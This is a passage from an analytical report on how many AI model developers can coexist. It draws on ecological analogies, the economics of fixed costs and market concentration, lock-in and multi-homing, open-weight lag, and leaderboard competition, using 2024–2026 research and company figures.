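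AI also changes its environment in a way that could reduce variety. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how text written by models enters the training data of later models, and cites evidence that performance and diversity can decline over the generations. In Gilestro's mathematical model, adding one real example in each generation preserves about two thirds of the original diversity, and adding ten preserves 95%, however many model-written examples there are. Protecting a particular rare item takes far more real data. An item that occurs once in 10,000 examples needs about 10,000 real examples per generation for a 63% chance of appearing.

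Frequency-dependent selection would be the strongest protection for plurality, because it directly penalises whatever is common. Attackers may concentrate on the most widely used AI model, much as parasites do on a common host, and some customers will want an alternative to it. These pressures would hold the leading model back only if its weaknesses could not be fixed without making it worse at something else. Popularity could also help a model by bringing in revenue and attracting developers who build on it. Frequency dependence would then favour the common model and speed up convergence.

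Plankton are therefore good evidence that intense competition does not always produce a single winner. They are weaker evidence about AI, because three of the four steps depend on constraints that always hold in biology but may not hold for AI.

### Family trees on Hugging Face

Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, has an unusually complete record of which AI models were derived from which. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, traced the family trees of 1.86 million models there. One tree starts with an IBM language model and contains 146 descendants over five generations. The IBM model had 18 direct derivatives, but only two of those had derivatives of their own.

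Laufer and colleagues treated each model's metadata, such as its licence, task and languages, as its DNA, and measured how much the wording overlapped between relatives. Models from the same family resembled each other more than random pairs did, but two models fine-tuned from the same parent were more alike than either was to the parent. Random changes would have left each model closer to the parent than to its sibling, so developers must have been changing the models in similar directions.

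The changes in language show that models can specialise without dividing up a market. Base models tended to list many languages and their descendants only one or a few, which looks like specialisation, but the descendants drifted overwhelmingly towards English. If they were partitioning resources to avoid competition, as some species do, we would expect them to spread across the available niches rather than concentrate on the largest one.

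The record is limited as evidence about competition because metadata describes a model without measuring its behaviour. Sibling models may also look alike partly because shared software fills in their documentation automatically. Models that nobody uses stay in the count, so the family trees show which models were created much better than which have fallen out of use.

*Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (Cebrian, 2026) uses the same data to study the spread of models that handle both images and text. In biology, a founder effect occurs when a few individuals start a new population and their traits become common in it. Of 1,063 fine-tuned image-and-text models with a recorded parent, 94.5% came from a parent that already handled both. Text-only parents produced such a model in only 50 of 22,928 cases (0.2%).

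About 60% of image-and-text models had no recorded parent, so newcomers apparently opened up this niche more often than established text models adapted to it. Over the whole period, three parent models accounted for 48.9% of the recorded cases in which developers fine-tuned one image-and-text model from another. A few parent models dominated early on, but developers later built on a larger number of them, so the early leaders did not permanently shut others out. Most of these developers were adapting free models, however, so their experience may not carry over to companies that need billions of dollars to compete.

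### Learners that specialised without instructions

*Emergent Specialization in Learner Populations* (Li, 2026) tested whether competition alone can make learners specialise. Eight simple learning programs competed at prediction tasks in six areas, including weather, commodity prices and New York taxi traffic. Conditions changed from round to round (the weather, for example, could be clear, cloudy, rainy or extreme), and the programs could choose among five prediction methods. In each of 500 rounds, only the program with the highest reward learned from the result.

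Li measured specialisation on a scale from 0, for a program with no preference among conditions, to 1, for a program that preferred only one. Programs that chose methods at random scored 0.13 on average. Competing programs scored 0.33, and 0.75 when they also got a bonus for doing well in their preferred conditions. On average, the specialised groups performed 26.5% better than groups that always used the single best method.

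So competition produced specialists without anyone assigning roles. But Li designed the sets of methods so that different ones worked best in different conditions, which built in the trade-off that AI may lack. Li considers that trade-off necessary, along with varied conditions and limited rewards. How the programs learned also mattered. In four of the areas, Li tried three standard algorithms for training groups of learners, which scored only 0.17 on average.

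No program could go bankrupt either, so the experiment shows how survivors divide up the work, not how many survive. Only the winner learned from each round, so losers could not catch up by studying what had worked. But AI developers can catch up by distilling a rival's model or training on the tasks where their own does badly.

Li did not compare the groups with a single program that switches to the best method for each condition. That program would be the closest counterpart to a general-purpose model, and no group of specialists could beat it on accuracy because it would always use the best method. Specialists would need some other advantage, such as lower cost.

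### What the analogy can predict

*The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) uses models of populations and ecosystems to derive three indicators for assessing the risk from AI applications.

The test of growth when rare is ecology's most useful contribution to estimating how many competitors can last. Suppose a new AI company has 1% of the market. If it can gain customers at prices that cover its costs, and today's leaders could do the same if they fell to 1%, several suppliers should be able to last. If small companies grow only while investors cover their losses, plurality depends on continued investment. Market shares cannot distinguish these cases, but data on prices, costs and small companies' growth might.

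The theory also predicts the direction of some changes. Weaker companies should be able to survive larger gaps in quality if breadth has greater drawbacks or customers' needs become more specialised. A general model that becomes best at one task after another should have the opposite effect.

Numerical predictions are much harder. The coexistence formula requires a value for how much one competitor's growth slows another's. Gause could treat that value as constant because his *Paramecium* did not change how they competed during the experiment. AI companies change their products and prices in response to each other, so the effect can change too. They can also buy a rival or persuade a government to restrict one, and the standard competition models have no terms for either.

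## How the cost of building models limits the number of builders

A small AI company can last only if it attracts customers at prices that cover its costs. Training a model costs the same whether it ends up with a thousand users or a hundred million. Large developers spread that cost over more sales, so they can charge prices that would bankrupt a small rival with an equally good model.

### Average cost and natural monopoly

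In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) analyse the economics of foundation models (the journal *Economic Policy* published the final version in 2025). They describe a large fixed cost for the first stage of training and a much smaller one for adapting the model to each area of use. Running the model for customers, which AI companies call inference, costs little per request, but the total grows with use. If F is the total fixed cost, c is the cost of one unit of use and q is the number of units sold, the average cost of a unit is:

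AC = F/q + c

As sales grow, F/q shrinks and the average cost falls towards c.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure that quarter, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. If half of that went to developing models and half to inference, F is $5 billion a quarter, c is 5/17 or about 29 cents per dollar of sales, and the average cost is 59 cents per dollar of sales.

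Now take a rival that spends as much on development and charges the same prices but sells one-fourth as much. Its average cost is 5/4.25 + 0.29, or about $1.47 per dollar of sales, before paying staff. It would need sales of about $7 billion a quarter to cover its computing costs alone.

A market is a natural monopoly if one firm can supply all of it at a lower total cost than two or more firms could. The usual example is water supply, where a second company would have to lay a second set of pipes. In the formula above, one firm that supplies a total quantity Q spends F + cQ, while n firms that each develop their own model together spend nF + cQ, so supply by one firm always costs less.

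One firm will not necessarily take over. Customers may want different models, in which case the extra development spending buys them variety. The formula also assumes that c stays constant, but c may rise when computing power is short. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of computing that quarter on short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than its multi-year ones. Revenue grew by 47% over the previous quarter, but the adjusted operating margin fell from 19% to 15%, largely because of this extra cost. A company that outgrows its supply of cheap computing power can lose some of the advantage of size.

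The fixed cost of building a model is also much larger than the cost of its final training run. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent $5 billion on R&D computing in 2024, but only 9.6% of it on the final training runs for the models it released. Most of the rest went on experiments, generating training data and models that OpenAI never released.

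The cost of final training runs has also risen more slowly than some people expected. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) cites a forecast by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that a single run would cost close to $1 billion in 2024 and up to $10 billion within two years. Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, uses Epoch AI's data up to July 2026 to estimate that the most expensive run cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023. Such estimates are very uncertain.

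### Why a bigger market may not mean more firms

The economist John Sutton explained in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) why some industries stay concentrated however large they grow, even though one would expect a larger market to cover the fixed costs of more firms. A sunk cost is money that a firm cannot get back if it leaves the market, such as what it spent on training a model. Sutton called a sunk cost exogenous if technology determines its size, and endogenous if firms choose its size to raise what customers are willing to pay, as they do with advertising and research.

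In a simple version of Sutton's model, N identical firms share a market with total sales of S and compete by choosing how much to produce. Each earns S/N² before sunk costs. New firms enter until that equals the sunk cost F, so:

N = √(S/F)

If the market (S) is worth $100 billion and the fixed cost of building a model (F) is $4 billion, the market can support five firms. If the market grows to $400 billion and F stays the same, it can support ten. But a larger market also makes a better product more profitable, so each firm has a reason to outspend the others. If F rises to $16 billion as a result, the market can still support only five firms, and customers get products that cost more to develop but no more suppliers to choose from.

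How many firms survive this escalation depends on how expensive quality is. Suppose that raising quality by 1% raises the sunk cost by β%. The number of firms then satisfies:

(N − 1)²/N = β/2

Market size has dropped out of the equation. If β is 3, doubling quality costs eight times as much, and N is about 3.2, which leaves room for three firms. If β is 10, doubling quality costs about a thousand times as much, and there is room for six. Steeply diminishing returns therefore allow more firms to survive, because outspending a rival achieves less. (Quality here means whatever customers will pay for, which may not track a model's test scores.)

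Sutton tested the theory on 20 food and drink industries in six countries. The minimum level of concentration fell as markets grew in industries where firms advertised little, such as salt and sugar, but not in those where they advertised heavily.

Spending on AI models looks endogenous, meaning that developers choose to spend more to get a better model. They can plan for this because researchers have found fairly regular relationships between a model's performance and the computing power that goes into it. Anthropic's spending on computing has grown about fourfold a year, from $433 million in 2023. By November 2026 the company had signed commitments worth $900.9 billion, half of which fall due by the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026).

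But the market has grown too. Korinek and Vipra warned that rising costs were quickly reducing the number of developers that a market of a given size could support, but they were unsure whether costs or expected profits would grow faster. Over the year to the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue grew about twelvefold, much faster than its computing costs usually grow. If the same were true across the industry, the market could support more developers than before. But Anthropic may have taken some of its new revenue from rivals, so we can't tell from its figures alone.

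### Chips, data and people

Korinek and Vipra expected computing power to remain a bottleneck, and it has. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes an estimate that the world's capacity to run models is growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand seems to be growing about tenfold.

The supply chain for chips is far more concentrated than the market for models. Nvidia's two-thirds share of the computing capacity in use adds more than 4,300 to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) by itself, so the effective number of chip designers is below 2.3 however the others divide the rest. TSMC has a near-monopoly on leading-edge manufacturing, so the effective number of manufacturers there is close to one. Three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make almost all high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts this memory at 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components, up from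 52% in early 2024.

A near-monopoly in chips need not lead to a monopoly in models, because a chip company usually gains from having several customers bid against each other. Nvidia, for example, has invested in several AI developers. In a shortage, though, developers that can sign long contracts or build for themselves have an advantage, and a typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion before it opens.

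Data and skilled staff also favour established companies. Developers have already used much of the good public text, and website owners have become more protective of theirs. One study that Korinek and Vipra cite found that 79% of US news sites blocked OpenAI's data-collecting programs. This scarcity helps companies with large private collections, such as Google and Meta. Developers can replace some human-written data with text that models generate, but this takes more computing power. Researchers prefer to work where there are plenty of chips and talented colleagues, so a newcomer has to pay extra to lure them away.

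### Tipping and vertical integration

A market tips when one company's lead becomes self-reinforcing and most customers end up using its product. Korinek and Vipra compare AI with the digital platforms of the early 2000s, where many companies entered and lost money for years before a shake-out left one or a few. They judge economies of scale in AI to be similarly large. Economies of scope are also large, because one general model can serve many industries and spread its training cost over all of them.

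Network effects, which make a service more valuable to each user as others join, are much weaker for AI models than for platforms. Developers can train on data from their users, but that is not the main source of improvement. User data can even help a company that is behind, if each additional batch is worth much less than the last.

Vertical integration, in which one company operates at several layers of the supply chain, creates a different danger. A company that sells computing power and also develops models could cut off rival developers or overcharge them. When Korinek and Vipra wrote their paper, Microsoft was OpenAI's only cloud provider and was building competing models.

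Buying from rivals has since become routine. Anthropic has committed to spending about $121.3 billion on Google's cloud. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* describes a further agreement with SpaceX, which owns xAI, at $1.25 billion a month. Google and SpaceX both sell models that compete with Anthropic's. Anthropic's large payments give them a reason to keep supplying it, but they might decide that the chips are worth more to their own AI teams. Anthropic plans to reduce its dependence by setting up its own data centres, as Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*.

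Integration can also increase competition. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Is GenAI Heading for a Tech Monopoly?* gives the example of Nvidia, whose partnership with CoreWeave, a newer cloud company, created a competitor for Amazon and Microsoft.

### Price cuts and new entrants

Competition increased while Korinek and Vipra were writing, which is the best evidence against a trend toward monopoly. At the time of their first draft, in September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 had a clear lead. By November 2024, 16 developers had models that surpassed the original GPT-4. Elon Musk's xAI reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. Users would be expected to prefer the highest-ranked model's answer to the second's only about 55% of the time. OpenAI had cut the cost of a given amount of output by 92% in less than 20 months, and many observers thought the leading companies' prices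 barely covered the cost of inference.

Prices that low are good evidence that firms are competing, but not that they can all last. If price falls to c, nobody recovers F, and some firms eventually have to leave the market or find another source of money. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection AI, Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google made one with Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra think the rising cost of staying in the market played an important part in these deals.

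Competition at the top remains close. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied for first on Epoch AI's capabilities index in October 2026, and that Gemini 4 Argon brought Google closer to the lead than it had been since February. Prices also remain under pressure. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million.

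But at least one leading developer now charges enough to cover more than the cost of inference. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter. It lost $567 million in the third, but would have made a profit without $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations.

Entry at the very top seems to have slowed. Epoch AI places five developers at the frontier of computing power in late 2025. Four of them made up Korinek and Vipra's ranking a year earlier, and the fifth, Meta, was already in the top ten. Newcomers have found it easier to enter slightly behind the leaders.

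### How followers catch up

A company that follows the leader does not have to repeat everything the leader paid for. It can read published research, study how a rival's model behaves, or skip failed alternatives once it learns that an approach works. It can also train its own model on the output of the leader's model, which is called distillation. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that the Chinese company MiniMax had extracted over 13 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose. A newcomer can also start from an open-weight model that someone else has already trained. Published research is less useful than it once was because the leading companies became more secretive after the release of ChatGPT in 2022.

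If copying lets followers run fewer experiments, they should spend a larger share of their research computing budget on final training runs. Denain and Wu tested this with figures from two newly public Chinese companies. MiniMax spent about 22.6% on final runs and Z.ai 12.3%, compared with OpenAI's 9.6%. MiniMax's share fits the prediction, but Z.ai's hardly does. Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive because it covers only three companies and has wide margins of error. The companies differ far more in their total spending on research computing, which was $141 million in a year for MiniMax and $216 million for Z.ai, compared with $5 billion for OpenAI in 2024.

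Waiting also saves money. Research summarised by Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief* found that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices fell for any earlier transformative technology.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models' scores on a common index. For each open-weight model, it identifies the first day on which a publicly available proprietary model had scored at least as high. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the current leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

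Open-weight models fall further behind every day until someone releases a better one. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot released it. The lags of earlier models at release show no clear trend. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in 2026.

Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on its general index in the first part of 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that the lag in cybersecurity was six to seven months in October. On a test of reasoning about furniture assembly, it was about seven months. All these figures compare released models, so the lag behind the models that leading companies use internally is probably longer.

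Catching up technically is easier than earning money from it. China's six leading AI companies, several of which release open-weight models, earn only about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Low prices are probably part of the reason, since anyone with enough chips can run an open-weight model and sell access to it.

Good imitations can also reduce the leaders' income. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes open-weight models that can do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's growth, and the fear this has raised that models will become a commodity. Imitation could therefore increase the number of followers while reducing the number of companies that can afford to build leading models.

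### How many frontier developers costs allow

Anthropic's operating expenses in the third quarter were $17.5 billion, including $10 billion for computing and $2 billion for donations, which left $5.5 billion for staff and everything else. By a rough estimate, a company with the same spending breaks even at quarterly sales of about $15 billion if that $5.5 billion is all fixed, or about $13 billion if it all rises in proportion to sales. At current prices, customers would have to spend roughly $60 billion a quarter to support four such companies.

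A larger market would not necessarily support more developers, because they might respond by spending more on each model, as Sutton's theory predicts. In the theory's simple version, plausible values of β give between three and six firms. That matches the present field, in which three companies are almost level at the top and five had the computing power to compete in late 2025.

The cost of building models therefore seems to allow for about three to six frontier developers, with a larger group a few months behind them. Dozens at the frontier would be very hard to sustain, but cost alone is no reason to expect only one. The number could be close to six if Google, Meta, Amazon and SpaceX keep funding AI from their other businesses. It would probably be close to three if cheap imitations pushed prices down, and it could fall to one if a leader used its own AI to improve its models faster than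 anyone could copy them.

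## What gathers users on one model and what divides them

Even if the market can support three to six frontier developers, most customers could still end up using the same one. This has happened with products that become more useful as more people use them, such as computer operating systems. In the 1980s the economist Brian Arthur built a model of such markets in which early luck can permanently determine which product wins.

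### Arthur's model of early luck

Suppose two products, A and B, compete for customers who arrive one at a time in random order. Half prefer A and half prefer B, and each customer picks one product and never switches. A customer's favourite is worth 10 points to them and the other product 6.5, and each product is worth 1 more point for every person already using it.

Say the first eight customers happen to prefer A, B, A, A, B, A, A and A. They all choose their favourites, so A has six users and B has two. The ninth customer prefers B, which is now worth 10 + 2 = 12 points. But A is worth 6.5 + 6 = 12.5, so the ninth customer chooses A. This extends A's lead, and everyone who comes later chooses A too.

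With these numbers, a product wins all future customers once it leads by four sales, which takes 16 customers on average. Although the products are equally good, whichever makes the first sale has a 62.5% chance of winning. If B is instead worth 1 extra point to everyone from the start, A still wins 37.5% of the time despite being worse.

The outcome depends heavily on how much each user adds to a product's appeal. If each adds 0.01 points instead of 1, a product needs a lead of 351 customers before people who prefer its rival will choose it, and that lead takes about 123,000 arrivals on average to build. If the benefit stops growing once it reaches 3 points, nobody ever gives up their favourite and the market splits about evenly.

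Competing technologies can coexist for a long time when customers differ or can switch, according to research described in *Competition, Switching, and Control in Coupled Adoption-Opinion Dynamics* (2026). Early rankings can also reverse, as those of BlackBerry and Windows Mobile did in 2007 and 2008 while Apple's iPhone was spreading.

### How strongly each force holds AI users

Direct network effects are weak for AI models, since a chatbot answers a question just as well if nobody else uses it. The OECD policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* lists network effects as a risk for applications built on AI models but not for the models themselves.

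Usage data could produce a similar effect, because more users supply more data, which improves the model and attracts still more users. The OECD lists this as a risk for foundation models but does not estimate its size. Egan, Russel and colleagues (2026), in *Competition in Generative AI*, point out that consumers' data may matter most, because AI companies generally do not train on their business customers' data. Their records of card payments by 174 million consumers show that 2.4% of US consumers paid for an OpenAI product in April 2026 and 0.5% paid for an Anthropic one. Yet the two companies' best models tied for first on Epoch AI's capabilities index that October. If consumer data were decisive, OpenAI should have been ahead, since it had nearly five times as many paying consumers.

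Switching costs also look low for consumers. Egan and colleagues found that the major AI providers keep only 20% to 45% of their paying customers for a year, a smaller share than many other subscription businesses keep. Some of those who left may have gone back to a free version of the same assistant, so the figures probably overstate losses to rivals. But switching between providers rises around major model releases.

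Stored memory may come to tie users more strongly to one assistant, because switching is hard if a rival has to start without knowing their projects, habits and contacts. *Competition at Risk in Generative AI Markets* (Küsters and Kullas, 2026) identifies personalised AI agents as the next area of competition. Up to April 2026, memory, habit and every other tie together kept fewer than half of paying customers for a year, so the effect of memory was limited. These retention figures cannot be used to determine how people will behave once an assistant has years of their history. A marked rise in retention would suggest that AI was becoming more like the market in Arthur's model.

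MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don’t Tell Us* suggests that businesses may stay with a model because testing a replacement is expensive or because they have built their software around it. They may also stay because the models differ in ways that matter to them, so loyalty alone is poor evidence of lock-in.

Default placement and bundling help companies that already have large audiences. Google can show Gemini to users of its other products who never looked for a chatbot. *Three Strategic Bets on AI's Future*, a study of app-store data on seven assistants from May 2023 to December 2025, describes Gemini's strategy as defending Google's ecosystem through broad distribution. But ChatGPT had by far the largest market share, so wide distribution did not decide the early contest. Distribution could matter more among people who use free assistants and rarely compare them, but card-payment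 data don't cover these users.

### Different jobs and several suppliers

Businesses use AI for jobs that vary greatly in difficulty. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, studied use of OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software developers access to hundreds of models. No model led in every type of work. The models people used for programming averaged 0.51 on a 0-to-1 index of test scores, and those they used for translation averaged 0.32. Users paid an average of $0.17 per million input tokens (fragments of words) for translation and $1.40 for search engine optimisation.

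Customers did not choose on price alone. Open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed models with similar test scores, but in December 2025 they handled only about a quarter of the traffic. Either customers will pay for something the tests don't measure, or they distrust the cheaper models. When Anthropic released a new Sonnet model, it mostly replaced older Sonnet models and drew little traffic from other companies' models. These figures come disproportionately from young technology firms, and nearly half of the recent traffic was programming.

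Individuals also divide their work among models. *One Is Not Enough* (2026) reports interviews with people who use several. One person had ChatGPT write an essay and Claude polish the style. Another pasted ChatGPT's answer into Gemini to find supporting evidence, then took the evidence back to ChatGPT and asked whether it was correct.

Using several competing suppliers, which economists call multi-homing, reduces an early leader's advantage because choosing one product doesn't mean rejecting another. How common it is depends on who is counted. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) surveyed 388 active users of AI assistants and found that over 80% used two or more. *Contested Ground* (Asoni, Farronato and colleagues, 2025) found that companies also use several providers, probably because they are wary of lock-in. But Egan and colleagues found that multi-homing has declined among paying users as each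 provider's product has become more capable.

Many companies that use several models rely mainly on one. Demirer and colleagues also found that the share of customers of Microsoft's Azure cloud service using more than one model in a given month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to 50% in mid-2025. But most of those using more than one gave over 90% of their work to a single model. OpenAI's models were the only ones widely used on Azure at the time, so many of these companies may have been choosing between models from one supplier.

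Software can now choose a model for each request, which makes switching much easier. OpenRouter, for example, can direct requests according to price or speed and use another model if one fails. Constant switching is not necessarily best, because a new model has to process the earlier steps of a task again, and the customer may lose the discount that providers give for text they have already processed. *MTRouter* (2026) tested a system that chooses a model at each step of a long task, and found that its success did not come from switching more often.

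Automatic routing could even increase concentration within a type of work. If one model offers the best value for translation, routing software could immediately send it nearly all translation requests, while human customers would switch gradually. Routing removes the advantage of being the established supplier, but a model that is only slightly worse than the best could get almost none of the work.

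### Governments that want their own AI

Some customers will accept a worse model to avoid depending on a foreign one. Chatham House, a British policy institute, argues that rising tension between countries, defence spending and distrust of foreign suppliers may make the AI industry multipolar. Governments increasingly want domestic systems, even when they cost more or are less mature. Military contracts could help smaller national industries grow, as they once did in Silicon Valley. Chatham House calls its conclusions speculative and acknowledges that the United States and China remain firmly in the lead.

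If a ministry buys only domestic AI, foreign developers cannot win its business by improving their models, so domestic and foreign suppliers compete for fewer of the same customers. This demand could keep weaker developers in business more reliably than a temporary price advantage, but only while the policy lasts and the country can get chips.

National suppliers would not necessarily add new model lineages, because a country could adapt a foreign open-weight model, run it in its own data centres and call it sovereign AI.

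Outside government, people choose foreign models for more ordinary reasons. *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets* (Wang and Siler-Evans, 2026) tracked visits to American and Chinese AI websites from 135 countries and examined whether price, language support and diplomacy explained which ones people used. The OECD reports that language models still perform significantly worse in other languages than in English, which gives local developers a chance to compete.

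### When it pays to use a different model

In some work, people lose out by using the same model as everyone else. A job applicant gains little from a polished cover letter if every other applicant has nearly the same one. Raghavan (2024), in *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI*, describes this as a game. Each player uses an AI model to produce one answer, and players who produce the same answer share its value. Players can make a model's output more or less random, but they cannot change the order in which it ranks possible answers. Users of the same model therefore tend to get similar results.

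Suppose two players use the same model and choose between two answers, worth 3 and 2, splitting the value if they choose the same one. If one player gives the better answer with probability p, the other earns an average of 3 − 1.5p by giving it too, or 1 + p by giving the worse answer. These are equal when p = 0.8, so in equilibrium each player gives the worse answer a fifth of the time, whereas a player with no competitor would always give the better one. The players' combined earnings are highest when both use p = 0.6. This illustrates a general result that competition makes answers more varied, but less varied than would be best for everyone.

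When players can also choose between models, the one that is better in isolation may end up with fewer users. Suppose model A reliably gives one answer worth 10, while model B picks at random among three other answers worth 8 each. Anyone playing alone should use A. With 17 players, though, the game is in equilibrium when five use A and twelve use B. The five share 10 points and the twelve share nearly 24, so everyone gets about 2, and nobody would gain by switching models.

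Raghavan proves that a model can be sure of holding the whole market only if it ranks every answer in exactly the right order. Any other model would lose a share to some possible rival once there were enough players, though a rival can be bad enough to attract nobody.

To test the theory, Raghavan had language models play Scattergories, a game in which players name something that fits a category and starts with a given letter. The experiment used six open-weight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, 25 combinations of letter and category, and up to 15 players. Another model judged whether the answers were valid. In the main tests, players who gave the same answer shared the point.

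With one player, Llama 3.1 gave a valid answer 92% of the time and Phi-3.5 68%. As the number of players grew, Phi-3.5 became the better choice, and a clear majority used it in equilibrium. Making Llama 3.1 more random mostly produced more varied wrong answers, while Phi-3.5 could produce many different valid ones. For every pair of models, both kept some users when there were enough players.

Rewording the prompt did little to help players stand out. Raghavan ran each model with 11 prompts at three levels of randomness, and a clustering algorithm separated the results perfectly by model. In another experiment, four image generators competed to match real app icons, and the most accurate one did not drive out the other three.

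The game applies only where being different has value. Two doctors lose nothing by reaching the same correct diagnosis, and most people who ask for help with a tax form do not want an original answer. Such competition should therefore preserve variety much better in advertising and fiction than in medicine or accounting.

### Developers competing on one leaderboard

Developers also compete for places on public rankings. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) presents a model in which developers divide their investment among capabilities such as coding and mathematics. Each developer tries to maximise its average chance of beating a rival in a direct comparison, minus its spending. The weight on each capability is the same for all developers.

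If two developers turn investment into capability in the same way, there is an equilibrium in which they build models with identical strengths. If each has a comparative advantage, they may specialise. In one example, one developer's investment in coding is four times as productive as the other's, and the reverse is true for mathematics. In equilibrium, each invests only in its stronger subject, where it wins two thirds of the comparisons. The first unit of investment in its weaker subject would return only half its cost.

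Developers with different advantages can still build similar models. In another example, two developers get good results from different kinds of investment, but one capability counts for 65% of the leaderboard score. Both put all their money into whatever improves that capability most, and their models end up with a nearly identical balance of strengths.

Raman and colleagues then used votes from LM Arena, a website where people choose between two anonymous models' answers, to compare developers in eight categories from March 2024 to September 2026. They adjusted for each developer's overall strength and each category's difficulty. The developers' relative strengths were about as similar as random shuffling would produce, so there was little sign of one common profile. But some developers clustered together. Google and Meta were relatively strong in creative writing and relatively weak in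 coding and mathematics, while OpenAI and Anthropic fell into a different group. In 29 of 104 combinations of developer and category, the developer stayed on the same side of its expected score in every quarter.

Developers were also catching up with each other. For every 10 points a developer trailed the best rival in a category, its next release tended to improve by an extra 4.8 points there. The gap between the top model and the tenth-ranked one shrank by 53% between July 2024 and September 2026, and the gap to the fiftieth by 66%. Specialisation increased and then decreased.

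This is good evidence that performance has converged while some relative strengths have lasted. It is weaker evidence about monoculture, because the adjustment for difficulty removes any weakness that all the models share. It also doesn't show that leaderboards caused the convergence, since developers might have copied each other's methods or fixed their worst faults without any public ranking.

### RAND's model of several ecosystems

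The American research organisation RAND published a model in April 2026 in which several AI ecosystems spread at the same time. Pascal's Chatbot Q&As' *The AI market is unlikely to settle into a simple winner-take-all outcome*, a newsletter summary written by ChatGPT, describes it as an extension of the Bass model, a standard model of how new products spread. If F is the share of potential customers who have already adopted a product, the Bass model gives the rate of new adoption as:

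dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

Here p measures how readily people adopt on their own, and q measures how strongly they imitate others. Adoption speeds up as the number of people to imitate grows, then slows as the market runs out of new customers.

RAND's model also includes switching between ecosystems and relative net value, which is the value a customer sees in a system, minus its cost, compared with the alternatives. Customers weigh capability, reliability and price differently, so expensive frontier models, cheap models and specialised ones can all grow together. An early start helps, but a later entrant can win a segment by offering enough extra value. Switching costs delay such changes but don't prevent them. RAND also warns governments that a general subsidy for adopting AI may mostly benefit foreign suppliers if their products are already the strongest.

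Part of this coexistence may be temporary. Only 2.9% of US consumers paid for one of the four major AI services in April 2026, so each provider could still gain many customers without taking any from a rival. The app-store study found that major launches usually coincided with growth in the whole category. *New Study Finds AI Assistant Market Isn't Zero-Sum* (University of Maryland's Smith School, 2026) reports that the researchers warn coexistence may fade as growth slows and capital becomes harder to raise. RAND's case for lasting coexistence depends on customers continuing to want different things after the market stops growing.

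### Why the models disagree

Arthur and Raghavan reach opposite conclusions because popularity makes a product more attractive to the next customer in Arthur's model and less attractive in Raghavan's game. Which assumption fits depends on what the AI is used for. Arthur's fits an office assistant that works best when all of a person's colleagues have it, while Raghavan's fits a tool for writing advertisements.

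Raghavan differs from Raman and colleagues on whether similarity is a disadvantage. A Scattergories player loses by giving the same answer as someone else. On a leaderboard that compares two models at a time, a developer gets full credit for beating a rival, even if ten other models would have beaten it with the same answer. Developers are therefore free to pursue the same capabilities. Raghavan suggests that comparing many answers at once might produce a different ranking, since similar chatbots would split the votes and a weaker but distinctive one could do well.

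Egan and colleagues found that consumers increasingly treat AI services as close substitutes, while Demirer and colleagues and Raman and colleagues found lasting differences between models. Both findings can be true, because a difference in coding ability that matters to a software company may go unnoticed by someone who wants a recipe. Plurality therefore probably has a firmer basis among business customers with specialised needs than among ordinary subscribers.

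Low switching costs prevent an early leader from locking in customers, but they do not guarantee that several suppliers will survive. They also force companies with similar products to compete on price, which makes it harder to recover the cost of building a model. Egan and colleagues expect consumers to receive much of the benefit for this reason. They also found that consumers care enough about quality that a provider could gain market power if no rival could match its model.

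## The record of concentration in software and cloud computing

Software, like AI models, costs a lot to build and little to copy. Several software markets are old enough to show what happened after the early rush of competitors. The table below compares five of them with cloud computing.

The shares for operating systems, browsers and search are rounded worldwide figures for 2025 from StatCounter, which counts visits to a large sample of websites. The cloud shares are the estimates for the third quarter of 2026 that Haranas reported. The last row covers customer relationship management (CRM) software, which companies use to track customers and sales. Its figures are the research firm IDC's estimates of revenue in 2024.

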